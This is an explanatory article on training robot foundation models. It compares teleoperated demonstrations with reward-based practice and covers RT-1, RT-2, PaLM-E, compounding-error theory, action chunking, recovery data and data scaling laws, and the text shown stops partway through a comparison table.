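# Demonstrations and Rewards in Training Robot Foundation Models: What Each Costs and What Each Can Do

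## What RT-2 and PaLM-E learned from

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use for many robot tasks. PaLM-E and RT-2, which Google researchers published in 2023, are two early examples. Both started from models that had already learned from text and images on the web. For physical movement, both relied largely on recordings of people steering robots through small jobs, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. These recordings take a long time to make. The main alternative is practice, in which a robot attempts a task by itself and receives a score.

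### Showing and scoring

Several laboratories test robot arms by having them pick up a charger and push it into a power strip. In the version that *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes, the plug lies near the strip in a slightly different position each time. The robot has to grasp it accurately, line it up with the socket and control the push so that the plug does not jam or collide. Each command to the robot consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

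The program that chooses those numbers is called a policy. Today it is usually a neural network that takes what the robot senses as input. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) writes the policy as π(a | i, x₀, …, xₜ), where a is an action, i is the instruction ("plug in the charger") and the x's are the camera images so far. The policy gives a probability to every possible action. The robot draws one action according to those probabilities, carries it out, takes a new image and repeats until the attempt ends.

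One way to obtain a policy is to show the robot what to do. In teleoperation, a person drives the arm with controls while a computer records the images, the robot's position and every command. Each recording is a demonstration. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in these recordings. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the network predicts the next action at each step of a recording, and training adjusts the network to make the operator's real action more probable. Training minimizes −Σ log π(aₜ | i, x₀, …, xₜ), summed over all the steps of all the demonstrations.

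The other way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy tries actions and training favors those that lead to more reward. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on several tasks, including charger insertion. A person watched each attempt and labeled its end 1 for success or 0 for failure. This reward is sparse, meaning that the robot gets no reward before the end, so an attempt that leaves the plug a millimeter short of the socket scores the same as one in which the robot never picks it up.

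RL usually also discounts later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step. With a sparse reward, a success at step T is worth γ to the power T. If γ is 0.99, plugging in the charger is worth about 0.61 after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100, which gives the policy a reason to be quick. Behavior cloning has no such incentive, so the policy copies the operator's hesitations too.

A demonstration also carries much more information than a practice attempt of the same length. At three actions a second, a ten-second demonstration contains thirty examples, each showing which action to take. A ten-second practice attempt yields thirty actions and a single 1 or 0 for success or failure, with no indication of which actions caused the result. But a person has to control the robot throughout the demonstration, while the practice attempt only needs someone to judge it and put the plug back.

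### The RT-1 recordings

Both 2023 systems used RT-1, a policy from December 2022. RT-2 learned its movements from RT-1's demonstrations, and PaLM-E relied on RT-1 to carry out its kitchen plans. Brohan and colleagues gathered about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months with 13 robots, each a single arm with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled base. They collected the demonstrations in practice rooms that copied parts of a real office kitchen.

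At the start of each recording, the robot drove itself to its station. To keep the dataset balanced, software had already picked an instruction and a scene arrangement, which the robot relayed to the operator. The operator stood within sight of the robot and controlled it with two virtual-reality remotes. Moving or turning a remote moved or turned the robot's hand, and a joystick drove the base.

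The recordings cover 744 instructions but far fewer skills, because the team counted each pairing of a verb with its objects as a separate instruction. Four skills account for 713 of them: picking something up, moving it near something else, putting it into a container and taking it out again. The rest involve drawers, standing things upright, knocking them over and a few longer jobs such as opening a jar. None of the instructions resembles pushing a plug into a socket.

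The dataset averaged about 590 demonstrations per robot per month and 175 per instruction. The demonstrations were unevenly spread across instructions, so capping each instruction at 200 removed about half of the data. When the team trained a policy on this smaller set, success on familiar instructions fell from 97% to 71%, and success on new combinations of familiar skills and objects fell from 76% to 52%. When they instead dropped a quarter of the instructions but kept 97% of the demonstrations, the success rates were 86% and 67%, respectively.

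Brohan and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. Averaged over all their tests of generalization, the model scored 73% with the full dataset, 50% with half of it, and 54% without the 3% of recordings that covered a quarter of the instructions. Losing that 3% lowered the score nearly as much as losing half the recordings. The conclusion holds for new situations, but quantity still matters, since halving the dataset lowered the score on familiar instructions from 97% to 71%.

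RT-1's developers acknowledge that an imitation policy like theirs may never do better than the people it copies, and that RT-1 could not produce a motion that was not in its data.

### PaLM-E: plans in words

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) connected image encoders to PaLM, a Google language model, so that a single network could take in both pictures and words. The largest version has 562 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The model outputs only text. If a person says a drink has spilled and asks for something to clean it up, PaLM-E writes a plan one step at a time: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user, put it down.

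A separately trained policy turns each step of PaLM-E's plan into movement. In the kitchen, that policy was RT-1. On a tabletop where a robot pushed colored blocks, PaLM-E issued about one short instruction a second, and another policy turned these into movements at a rate of five a second. PaLM-E received a new camera image after every step, so it could change the plan if a grasp failed or somebody interfered.

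Driess and colleagues report that only 8.9% of the examples in PaLM-E's full training mixture came from robots: 3.1% from the kitchen robot, 4.2% from the block-pushing table and 1.6% from simulated stacking. The rest were captioned pictures, questions about pictures and some plain text, with one collection of captioned web images accounting for more than half of the whole mixture. Even the robot examples mostly taught PaLM-E to write plans and answer questions about a scene.

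PaLM-E needed only a small amount of robot data to learn planning. Its kitchen planner learned from 2,912 sequences taken from runs of SayCan, an earlier Google system. For the tabletop planning tasks, between 10 and 80 examples each were enough to get useful results, though success rates on the harder tasks were well below 100%. RT-1, by comparison, learned from 130,000 demonstrations. The difference makes sense because a model can learn how to clean up a spill from the many texts that describe it, while people have written almost nothing about how far to turn a robot's wrist.

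PaLM-E's design therefore does not solve the problem of movement. Driess and colleagues assume that policies for a small set of skills already exist, and a workable plan can use only those skills. For the charger, PaLM-E could well write "pick up the charger" and "plug it into the power strip", but the robot can't carry out the second step until someone has trained a policy that can insert a plug.

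### RT-2: movements as tokens

RT-2 puts the planner and the policy into one network. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started with two models that could already answer questions about images, PaLI-X (5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion parameters), and trained them to output robot movements directly. Its term for the result, vision-language-action (VLA) model, is now standard for a model that takes camera images and an instruction, outputs robot actions, and is built on a pretrained image-and-text model.

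A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. To get movement out of such a model, Brohan and colleagues wrote movement in the same form. For one moment of the charger task, the conversion goes like this:

1. The recording holds a small displacement of the robot's hand: three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. An eighth value marks whether the attempt is over.
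2. The software divides the range of each of the seven continuous numbers into 256 equal bins and replaces the number with the index of its bin. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the forward direction runs from −10 cm to +10 cm. Each bin is then 0.78 mm wide, and a movement of 2 cm falls into bin 153.
3. It writes the eight values in a fixed order as a line of text, such as "1 153 128 128 128 128 128 255". With ranges centered on zero, 128 means practically no change.
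4. Each number becomes one token. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the team took the 256 tokens that it used least and gave them new meanings.
5. The training example pairs the camera image and a question, roughly "what action should the robot take to plug in the charger?", with that line of numbers as the correct answer. Training the model to predict the next token is then the same thing as behavior cloning.

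When the robot runs, the software reverses this process. It allows only valid action tokens, converts them into a displacement and sends that to the arm, and the camera supplies the next image. Bin 153 is converted back to 1.99 cm. With bins of this size, the rounding error can reach about 0.4 mm, which hardly matters for handling a soda can. It matters more for charger insertion, which Xu and colleagues count among the tasks that can require precision of a millimeter or less. Speed was also a constraint, as the largest RT-2 ran on cloud computers and produced one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

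Fine-tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained model something more specific. Brohan and colleagues kept the original web data in the mixture while fine-tuning RT-2 on the RT-1 demonstrations. They raised the weight of the robot data until it made up about half of the training mixture for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version. Robot data made up only 8.9% of PaLM-E's own training mixture. RT-2's share was much larger because it had to learn the movements as well.

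The team removed parts of this recipe to measure how much each contributed. The 5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of tests in unfamiliar conditions when trained from scratch, 42% when pretrained and then trained on robot data alone, and 44% when pretrained and then trained on both robot and web data. The pretrained 55-billion-parameter model succeeded in 52% with robot data alone and 63% with both. Most of the benefit came from pretraining, and continued training on web data helped the larger model more than the smaller one.

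In about 6,000 trials, the team compared RT-2 with RT-1 and several other policies trained on the same robot data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
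| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New environments, easier | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New environments, harder | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six "new" rows | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| New kinds of instruction: symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| New kinds of instruction: reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| New kinds of instruction: recognizing people | 20 | 53 | 43 |
| Average for new kinds of instruction | 17 | 60 | 40 |

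The web data made no difference on familiar instructions, only when something was new. The last four rows come from instructions that appeared in no robot demonstration, such as moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity or moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. RT-2 could connect "two plus one" with a card showing a 3 because its web training had covered both. The PaLM-E version's results need a qualification because its earlier training had included robot images resembling some of the test scenes, though none of the movements.

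In all of these tests, the robot is still only picking up, moving and putting down objects. Brohan and colleagues report in the RT-2 paper that the web data did not enable the robot to perform motions beyond the range of those in the demonstrations. They attribute this to the dataset's limited variety of skills. The robot failed at grasping an object by a particular part such as a handle, wiping with a towel, using tools, and precise work such as folding. In separate trials with a robot that pushed objects around a table, the model found the right pen but let it roll off the edge. Plugging in a charger requires many of the same skills, since the robot must hold the plug the right way round and insert it precisely. RT-2 could probably have found the charger and might have carried it to the power strip, but its training data contained no examples of insertion.

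*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later shift from tokens toward networks that generate continuous movements, although many recent models keep the tokens. The π0.6 model that Physical Intelligence used for charger insertion generates continuous movements. It produces 50 actions at a time, enough for one second, and the robot carries out perhaps the first 20 before the model predicts again from new observations. An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that a policy predicts and the robot carries out as one decision. The source of the movements has changed much less. Large VLA models still learn from human demonstrations, which for the largest models now total tens of thousands of hours.

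### Other ways to record a movement

RT-1's remotes are one of several ways to teleoperate a robot. An operator can also guide the arm by hand, or move a replica whose joints the real arm follows. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, find that all these methods produce actions the same robot can execute directly, but that each recording requires a robot, an operator and a reset of the scene. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that teleoperation is clumsy and often gives the operator no sense of touch, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are good enough for training.

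Much recent work therefore tries to record demonstrations without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) introduced a handheld gripper with a camera on it, which people can carry into ordinary kitchens and workshops. Software then reconstructs the hand's path from the video. This step can fail, and *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 60% of recordings from the original design survive processing. Newer designs add position trackers and sensors that measure how far the jaws are open. Gloves, motion-capture suits and exoskeletons also record the fingers, but a glove can capture a motion that the robot's hand can't physically make, a problem that *DexEXO* (2026) discusses. The device in *DEX-PHD* (2026) avoids this by mounting the robot's own hand on a portable handle. Video from cameras that people wear while they work is the cheapest kind of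 data to expand, and *EgoLive* (2026) favors it because it needs neither a robot nor a special gripper. However, video doesn't record contact forces, such as how hard someone pushes when plugging in a charger, and *DexEXO* notes that policies trained on video alone typically need extra teleoperated demonstrations.

Developers of language models did not face this difficulty, because their training text already existed. Potter cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text and finds no comparable public stock of robot data. Robot practice is another possible source, and RT-1 had already used it. Brohan and colleagues added 209,000 successful grasps that a different type of robot arm had made while learning by RL, without an operator. RT-1's success at picking objects out of a bin rose from 22% to 39%, and its kitchen performance dropped by only two points. When trained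 only on the other arm's grasps, it scored zero. If web data supplies the concepts but not the movements, it remains to be settled who supplies the movements and how much time and money that takes.

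## Why copying an expert takes so much data

Robot developers have to produce nearly all of their training data themselves, and copying an expert takes a lot of it. A small mistake can put the robot in a situation that no recording covers, and the recordings contain few examples of recovering from such situations. Operators also do the same task in different ways, and a policy that copies them will seldom outperform them.

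### The missing stock of movements

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset at that time held about one year of recordings. He wrote that matching the web data at that rate of collection would take another 100,000 years.

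The rate has risen sharply since then. *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026) cites an estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality data worldwide, or 57 years. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that by November 2026 NVIDIA had a million hours of data on people handling objects, or 114 years, and had published a tenth of it, so the gap with the web is now closer to a factor of 1,000 than 100,000.

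However, an hour of recorded human movement is less useful for training than an hour recorded on the robot. NVIDIA's recordings include video and head and hand tracking, but not a robot's joint torques or touch data. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers, then needed robot data to adapt it to real machines and collected about 7,200 hours on its own robots.

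The other large sources of data also have problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg considers it extremely difficult to extract precise 3D motion from it. Simulators can produce unlimited movements, but tiny errors in how they model contact and friction can make a grasp that works in simulation fail on a real object. Factory robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of it shows the same few motions. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, saved 22 years' worth of data in four years, all from handling packages.

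Action chunks and better action models can reduce the number of recordings that a task requires, but they don't add to this stock. The number required depends mostly on what happens after the policy makes a mistake.

### How small errors grow

A robot's actions affect what its camera shows next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. If the policy tilts a plug slightly too far, the next image shows a tilted plug, which may look like nothing in the demonstrations. Without a similar example to copy, the policy is more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the demonstrations.

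Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). On the states that the expert visits, the policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The chance that the policy makes at least one mistake during the attempt is at most εT.
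2. Until its first mistake, the policy is doing exactly what the expert would do, so it costs nothing extra.
3. After that mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration covered. In the worst case, every remaining step is bad, and there are at most T of them.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 bad steps. If mistakes did not spread, the expected number would be 0.1, a hundred times lower. Reaching 10 requires all the mistakes to fall on the first step. If they fall evenly over the attempt, the same worst-case reasoning gives about 5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it.

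Long tasks therefore require a very low error rate. To keep the bound at one bad step, a policy can err at most once in 10,000 steps when T is 100, and at most once in a million when T is 1,000. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let the policy attempt the task and record the states it reaches, including those its own mistakes lead to. An expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken, and the developers retrain the policy on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the developers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

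A policy trained with DAgger takes at most about uTε more bad steps than the expert, plus a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a couple of steps, u might be 2, and the example above gives 0.2 bad steps instead of 10, before the constant. If the robot has knocked the charger off the table and can't reach it, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The ε here also differs from the earlier one, because it measures errors on the states that the learner reached, which may be harder to get right.

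The team tested DAgger on video games, using a human expert for a driving game and a planning program for Super Mario. Labeling is harder for a robot arm, since few people can look at a picture of a plug and name the seven numbers that would move the arm correctly. Robotics groups therefore often use a version called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The person's actions during these takeovers serve as the labels, but someone has to watch the robot the whole time.

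### When the length of the task matters

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² in the bound depends on the training loss and on how one analyzes it. For more than a decade, researchers had commonly taken it as a basic weakness of behavior cloning. The paper studied the logarithmic loss, the same −Σ log π used to train RT-1. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state, the gap in total reward between expert and policy is at most about R × log|Π| / n. Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of different policies that the network could represent. If the robot gets a single point for plugging in the charger, R is 1 and T drops out of the bound. If it can earn up to a point at every step, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as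 with DAgger.

Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in 5% of attempts. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 100 complete demonstrations is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and after 200 demonstrations it is about 0.004%. Enough demonstrations therefore rule out every policy with a sizable chance of departing anywhere, and a policy that never departs from the expert never reaches an unfamiliar state. The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the task, because a longer demonstration also offers more places to catch a disagreement.

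Foster and colleagues assume that the network can represent the expert's behavior exactly and that one network handles every step. If each step had its own policy to learn, the factor T would return. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where no available policy matches the expert. Errors can then grow again under this loss, and computationally efficient methods can prevent this only up to a point. Robots that learn from human operators are probably often in this position. RT-1's operators, for example, watched the scene directly, so they could act on things the robot's camera did not show.

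The proof also requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly. That is reasonable for words or chess moves, but a robot's hand might move 2.0001 cm where the expert's moved 2 cm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner with n samples gets within about 1/n of the right value everywhere but is never exactly right.

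They then proved that such tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances fade on their own. For some tasks lasting T steps, the error during execution is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That exponential factor is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The proof uses two possible worlds with different physics. In each, the expert's corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would make the other world unstable. The learner has too few demonstrations to determine which world it is in, so copying the expert's corrections risks amplifying errors. Offline RL, which learns from recorded attempts, has the same problem if it has only these demonstrations.

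| Result | Extra cost as T grows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Up to εT² | The policy may never recover from a mistake |
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | About uTε, plus a constant | The expert labels states that the learner reaches |
| Foster and colleagues | None for a single reward at the end; proportional to T for a reward at every step | Exact matching is possible, the network can represent the expert, and the expert is deterministic |
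| Simchowitz and colleagues | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling | Continuous actions, unknown physics, narrow demonstrations, and a smooth policy that picks one action at a time |

The two recent results are compatible because they make different assumptions about actions and one of them concerns the worst case. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions and found that its loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Copying an expert can therefore work well with continuous actions, but a developer can't count on it. Turning movements into tokens, as RT-2 does, makes exact matching possible but adds rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can compound. In RT-2, the starting rounding error would be 0.4 mm.

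### Why action chunks help

A policy that chooses ten actions at a time makes only 10 decisions in 100 steps, but the smaller number of decisions explains little about how chunking could reduce compounding errors. If each action in the chunk still has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the whole chunk goes wrong about 1% of the time, and the Ross and Bagnell bound is again 10 bad steps.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use control theory to give a better explanation. Many policies output target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller pulls the hand toward each target. If two hands start 1 cm apart and receive the same targets, they end up close together. For example, if the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step, only about 1 mm is left after ten steps.

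A learned policy that looks at the scene before every step can keep a deviation from fading. If it has learned to react to its own deviations slightly wrong, it may push the hand further out each time. During a chunk it cannot react, so the deviation fades. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in stable systems like this one, sufficiently long chunks keep the total deviation within a constant multiple of the policy's error on the expert's states, however long the task is. The chunks do not have to be very long, but the robot has to execute them, because predicting many actions and carrying out only the first does not give the same protection.

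Their experiments support this. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems and found that policies using chunks of four or eight actions beat policies that chose one action at a time. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy in that simulation, because the system settled down on its own.

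Chunks fail when the underlying system is unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that they failed badly on a simulated running robot without a position controller. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for unstable systems in general, no method that learns from expert demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. The robot also can't respond to new observations while it carries out a chunk. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 may carry out 20 actions, or 0.4 seconds of movement, before it looks again, and a plug can slip in that time. If the plug ends up somewhere unfamiliar, the policy still has no example of what to do next.

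### Recoveries that nobody recorded

Skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings rarely show how to get out of it. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset. Only 3.68% of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the robot returns to an earlier, familiar position to try again. A correction, in which the robot continues from a bad position to finish the current part of the task, appeared in 16.58%.

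The team then collected recoveries on purpose. They trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run while an operator watched. When the robot seemed about to fail, the operator took over, moved it back to a familiar position, completed that part of the task and ended the attempt. They then trained the policy, still by imitation, on these interventions and on any attempts the robot finished without help, and repeated the cycle.

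Getting back to a familiar position is usually easier than finishing the job. A robot with a misaligned plug can recover by pulling it back a little to any of many positions, but the plug fits into the socket in only one. A policy that can recover also gets more than one try. If each try works 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot always manages to back out, it will succeed within three tries 94% of the time.

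In the team's test of putting a T-shirt on a hanger with two arms, a policy trained on 5 hours of this data succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. They compare this with an earlier system that reached 75% after about 89 hours and 5,345 ordinary demonstrations. Sixty trials are too few to tell the two success rates apart, and the systems came from different laboratories and used different models. In their own laboratory, Hu and colleagues report at least a twofold saving over ordinary demonstrations. That figure is safer to use in a budget, but it leaves out the time the operator spent watching attempts that succeeded without help. Successful attempts also took longer, because the robot spent time backing out and trying again.

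Zhang and colleagues studied a less laborious way to get similar data, by adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording. The robot carries out the disturbed command, but the dataset records the intended one, so it shows how the expert steers back. They mixed these recordings with undisturbed ones and proved that, in smooth systems, the deviation then grows at most in proportion to T. In simulation, the method did as well as DAgger without anyone watching the learner. However, the experts in those tests were trained programs, and the researchers warn that random disturbances may not suit very dexterous work. For example, a jolt could jam a plug as it enters a socket.

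Researchers still disagree about whether the expert has to see the learner's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, this isn't necessary. Hu and colleagues expect mistakes staged by people to differ from the ones a policy makes. Both may be right about different kinds of error, since random disturbances cover small drifts around the expert's path, while missing the collar of a shirt is a much larger failure. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates how far the policy tends to stray and adds noise of that size to the expert's interventions, which turns each intervention into several examples of recovery.

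### Operators who disagree

Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and the charger. Half the operators steer 5 cm to the left of it and half steer 5 cm to the right. A policy that predicts one number and is trained to minimize squared error learns the average, which is straight into the cup. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of simple regression policies, and adds that the choice usually matters only at certain moments. Once the gripper has passed the cup, there may be only one sensible path.

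More expressive action models can represent both routes. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement in several steps, so different random numbers can lead to different routes. Hu and colleagues' policy takes ten refinement steps to produce one second of movement. Chunks also help, because they keep the robot on one route for a while instead of letting it choose again at every time step.

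This may not be why these models succeed. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared them on common behavior-cloning benchmarks and concluded that they did better because they compute the action in stages, with training at each stage and a suitable amount of randomness, rather than because they can represent several routes. A simple regression policy with only two stages essentially matched the flow models. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed theoretically that diffusion policies can help even when the expert has only one method. However, standard benchmarks may contain less disagreement than a dataset from hundreds of operators, so the cup problem could still matter in datasets that large.

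Even an expressive model needs more demonstrations when operators use different methods. If two methods are equally common, each gets half of the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues found a related effect in theory. When an expert's actions vary at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T², even with the logarithmic loss. If mistakes are easy to recover from, the number can grow only in proportion to T.

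The model also copies bad methods as readily as good ones. If operators fumble the grasp in one recording out of five, a policy that reproduces the data faithfully will fumble about one time in five. Developers can discard poor recordings, but this shrinks an already small dataset. Giving operators consistent instructions also helps, but it removes some of the variety that the policy needs for new situations.

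### The demonstrator's limit

All the bounds above measure how far the policy falls short of the expert. With unlimited demonstrations the gap can shrink to zero, but the policy then does only as well as the person it copied. If operators plug in the charger in 90% of attempts and take 20 seconds each time, a policy that imitates them perfectly will also succeed 90% of the time and take 20 seconds. RT-1's developers acknowledged this limit for their own policy, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) treat it as a general rule in *π∗0.6*.

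In practice, policies can exceed this limit somewhat. Training only on successful recordings may raise a policy's success rate above the operators' own. Letting the policy retry can do the same if it has learned to recover from failed attempts. Predicting actions in chunks can keep a policy from stalling where an operator paused. None of these changes does much to push a policy toward movements faster than those in its training recordings.

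Teleoperation lowers the limit further. A person who could plug in a charger by hand in two seconds may take far longer by remote control, often with no sense of touch. Recording the human hand directly captures the faster movement, but the robot can't always make it. Scored practice rewards speed, and Amin and colleagues used it to surpass their operators' speed after training their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

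## Estimating how many demonstrations one task needs

The number of demonstrations a task needs depends above all on where the robot will do it. A policy for one table and one charger can work after about a hundred demonstrations, but a policy for any home has to handle rooms and chargers that appear in none of them. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this harder case in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* and fitted a formula to the results, so their study is a good place to start an estimate.

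### Rooms, objects and repeats

The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Most of the work went into two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse, which may lie at an angle, and places it facing forward on a mouse pad.

For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one room, then with one object in 32 rooms, then in 32 rooms with a different object in each, which they call environment-object pairs. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, room or pair, and about 90% were usable. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, rooms or pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations for them.

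Each policy had 40 trials, all with rooms or objects missing from the training data. A tester placed the object and ran every policy from that starting point in shuffled order, without knowing which was which. The tester gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum.

The mouse task shows what variety is worth. Each policy in this table learned from about 445 demonstrations, spread over different numbers of pairs.

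| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score in new rooms with new mice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.85 |

Extra demonstrations for the same pair soon stopped helping. With 8 pairs, the score was 0.62 at about 28 demonstrations per pair and 0.56 at 111. With 32 pairs, it rose from 0.85 at 14 per pair to 0.93 at 56, and was 0.92 at 111. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 per pair for tasks of similar difficulty and expect more dexterous tasks to need more.

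New rooms were harder for the policies than new objects. Policies trained on eight objects scored about 0.8 on unseen objects in both tasks, while policies trained in eight rooms scored only 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task in unseen rooms. Recording several objects in each room helped when there were few rooms, but the benefit was negligible with 16 rooms. The most efficient plan is therefore to bring one new object to each new room.

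### The recipe of 32 pairs

Lin and colleagues recommend 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each, or 1,600 demonstrations in total. They tested this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and four people collected the data in one afternoon.

| Task | Score | Success rate | Success rate in the worst room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 0.92 | 85% | 40% |
| Placing a mouse | 0.93 | 92.5% | 80% |
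| Folding a towel | 0.95 | 87.5% | 60% |
| Unplugging a charger | 0.89 | 90% | 60% |

Each success rate comes from 40 trials in eight new rooms. For a rate of 90%, the 95% interval is roughly 77% to 96%, so the differences between the tasks may be due to chance.

The score and the success rate measure different things, so a forecast that a policy will score 0.99 does not mean it will succeed 99% of the time. In the pouring task, a robot that does everything perfectly except for tipping the bottle slightly off center earns 8 of 9 points, or 0.89, but the attempt counts as a failure. A robot that pushes the bottle along before grasping it, pours correctly and sets it half on the coaster earns only 7 points, or 0.78, but the attempt counts as a success. The charger policy had the lowest score of the four but the second-highest success rate.

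### What a smaller gap costs

The formula concerns the gap between the score and a perfect 1. Lin and colleagues found that the gap falls roughly as a power of the number of pairs, X:

gap = β × X^α

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a straight line with slope α, which anyone can fit. For the mouse task, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The gaps with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs were 0.875, 0.854, 0.613, 0.442, 0.208 and 0.079.
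2. The best straight line through their natural logarithms drops by 0.474 with each doubling of X. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so α is −0.474 / 0.693, or about −0.68. The line starts at β = 1.26.
3. Halving the gap requires multiplying the number of pairs by 2^(1/0.68), which is about 2.8.
4. A score of 0.99 means a gap of 0.01. Solving 1.26 × X^−0.68 = 0.01 with the unrounded values gives about 1,190 pairs, in line with the 1,191 that Lin and colleagues project.

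At 50 demonstrations for each pair of room and mouse, 1,191 pairs would require 59,550 demonstrations. The recipe with 1,600 demonstrations already reached a score of about 0.93, so raising the score to about 0.99 would take about 37 times as much data. Finding 1,191 different rooms and mice might be harder than recording the demonstrations.

The exponent depends on the task and on what varies across the demonstrations. For pouring, the same fit gives −0.58, so halving the gap takes 3.3 times as many pairs. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, list exponents from −0.446 to −0.844 for Lin and colleagues' experiments. Halving the gap takes 4.7 times as many rooms or objects at −0.446 and 2.3 times as many at −0.844.

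### Two curves through the same six points

Lin and colleagues did not test the projection of 1,191 pairs. It extends a line fitted to six points to 37 times the largest number they tried, 32 pairs. The line is too low even there, giving 0.88 when the measured scores were 0.92 and 0.93.

An exponential curve, in which each added pair removes the same percentage of the remaining gap, fits the six mouse scores more closely. The table compares the two curves and extends them to 64 pairs.

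| Pairs | Measured score | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
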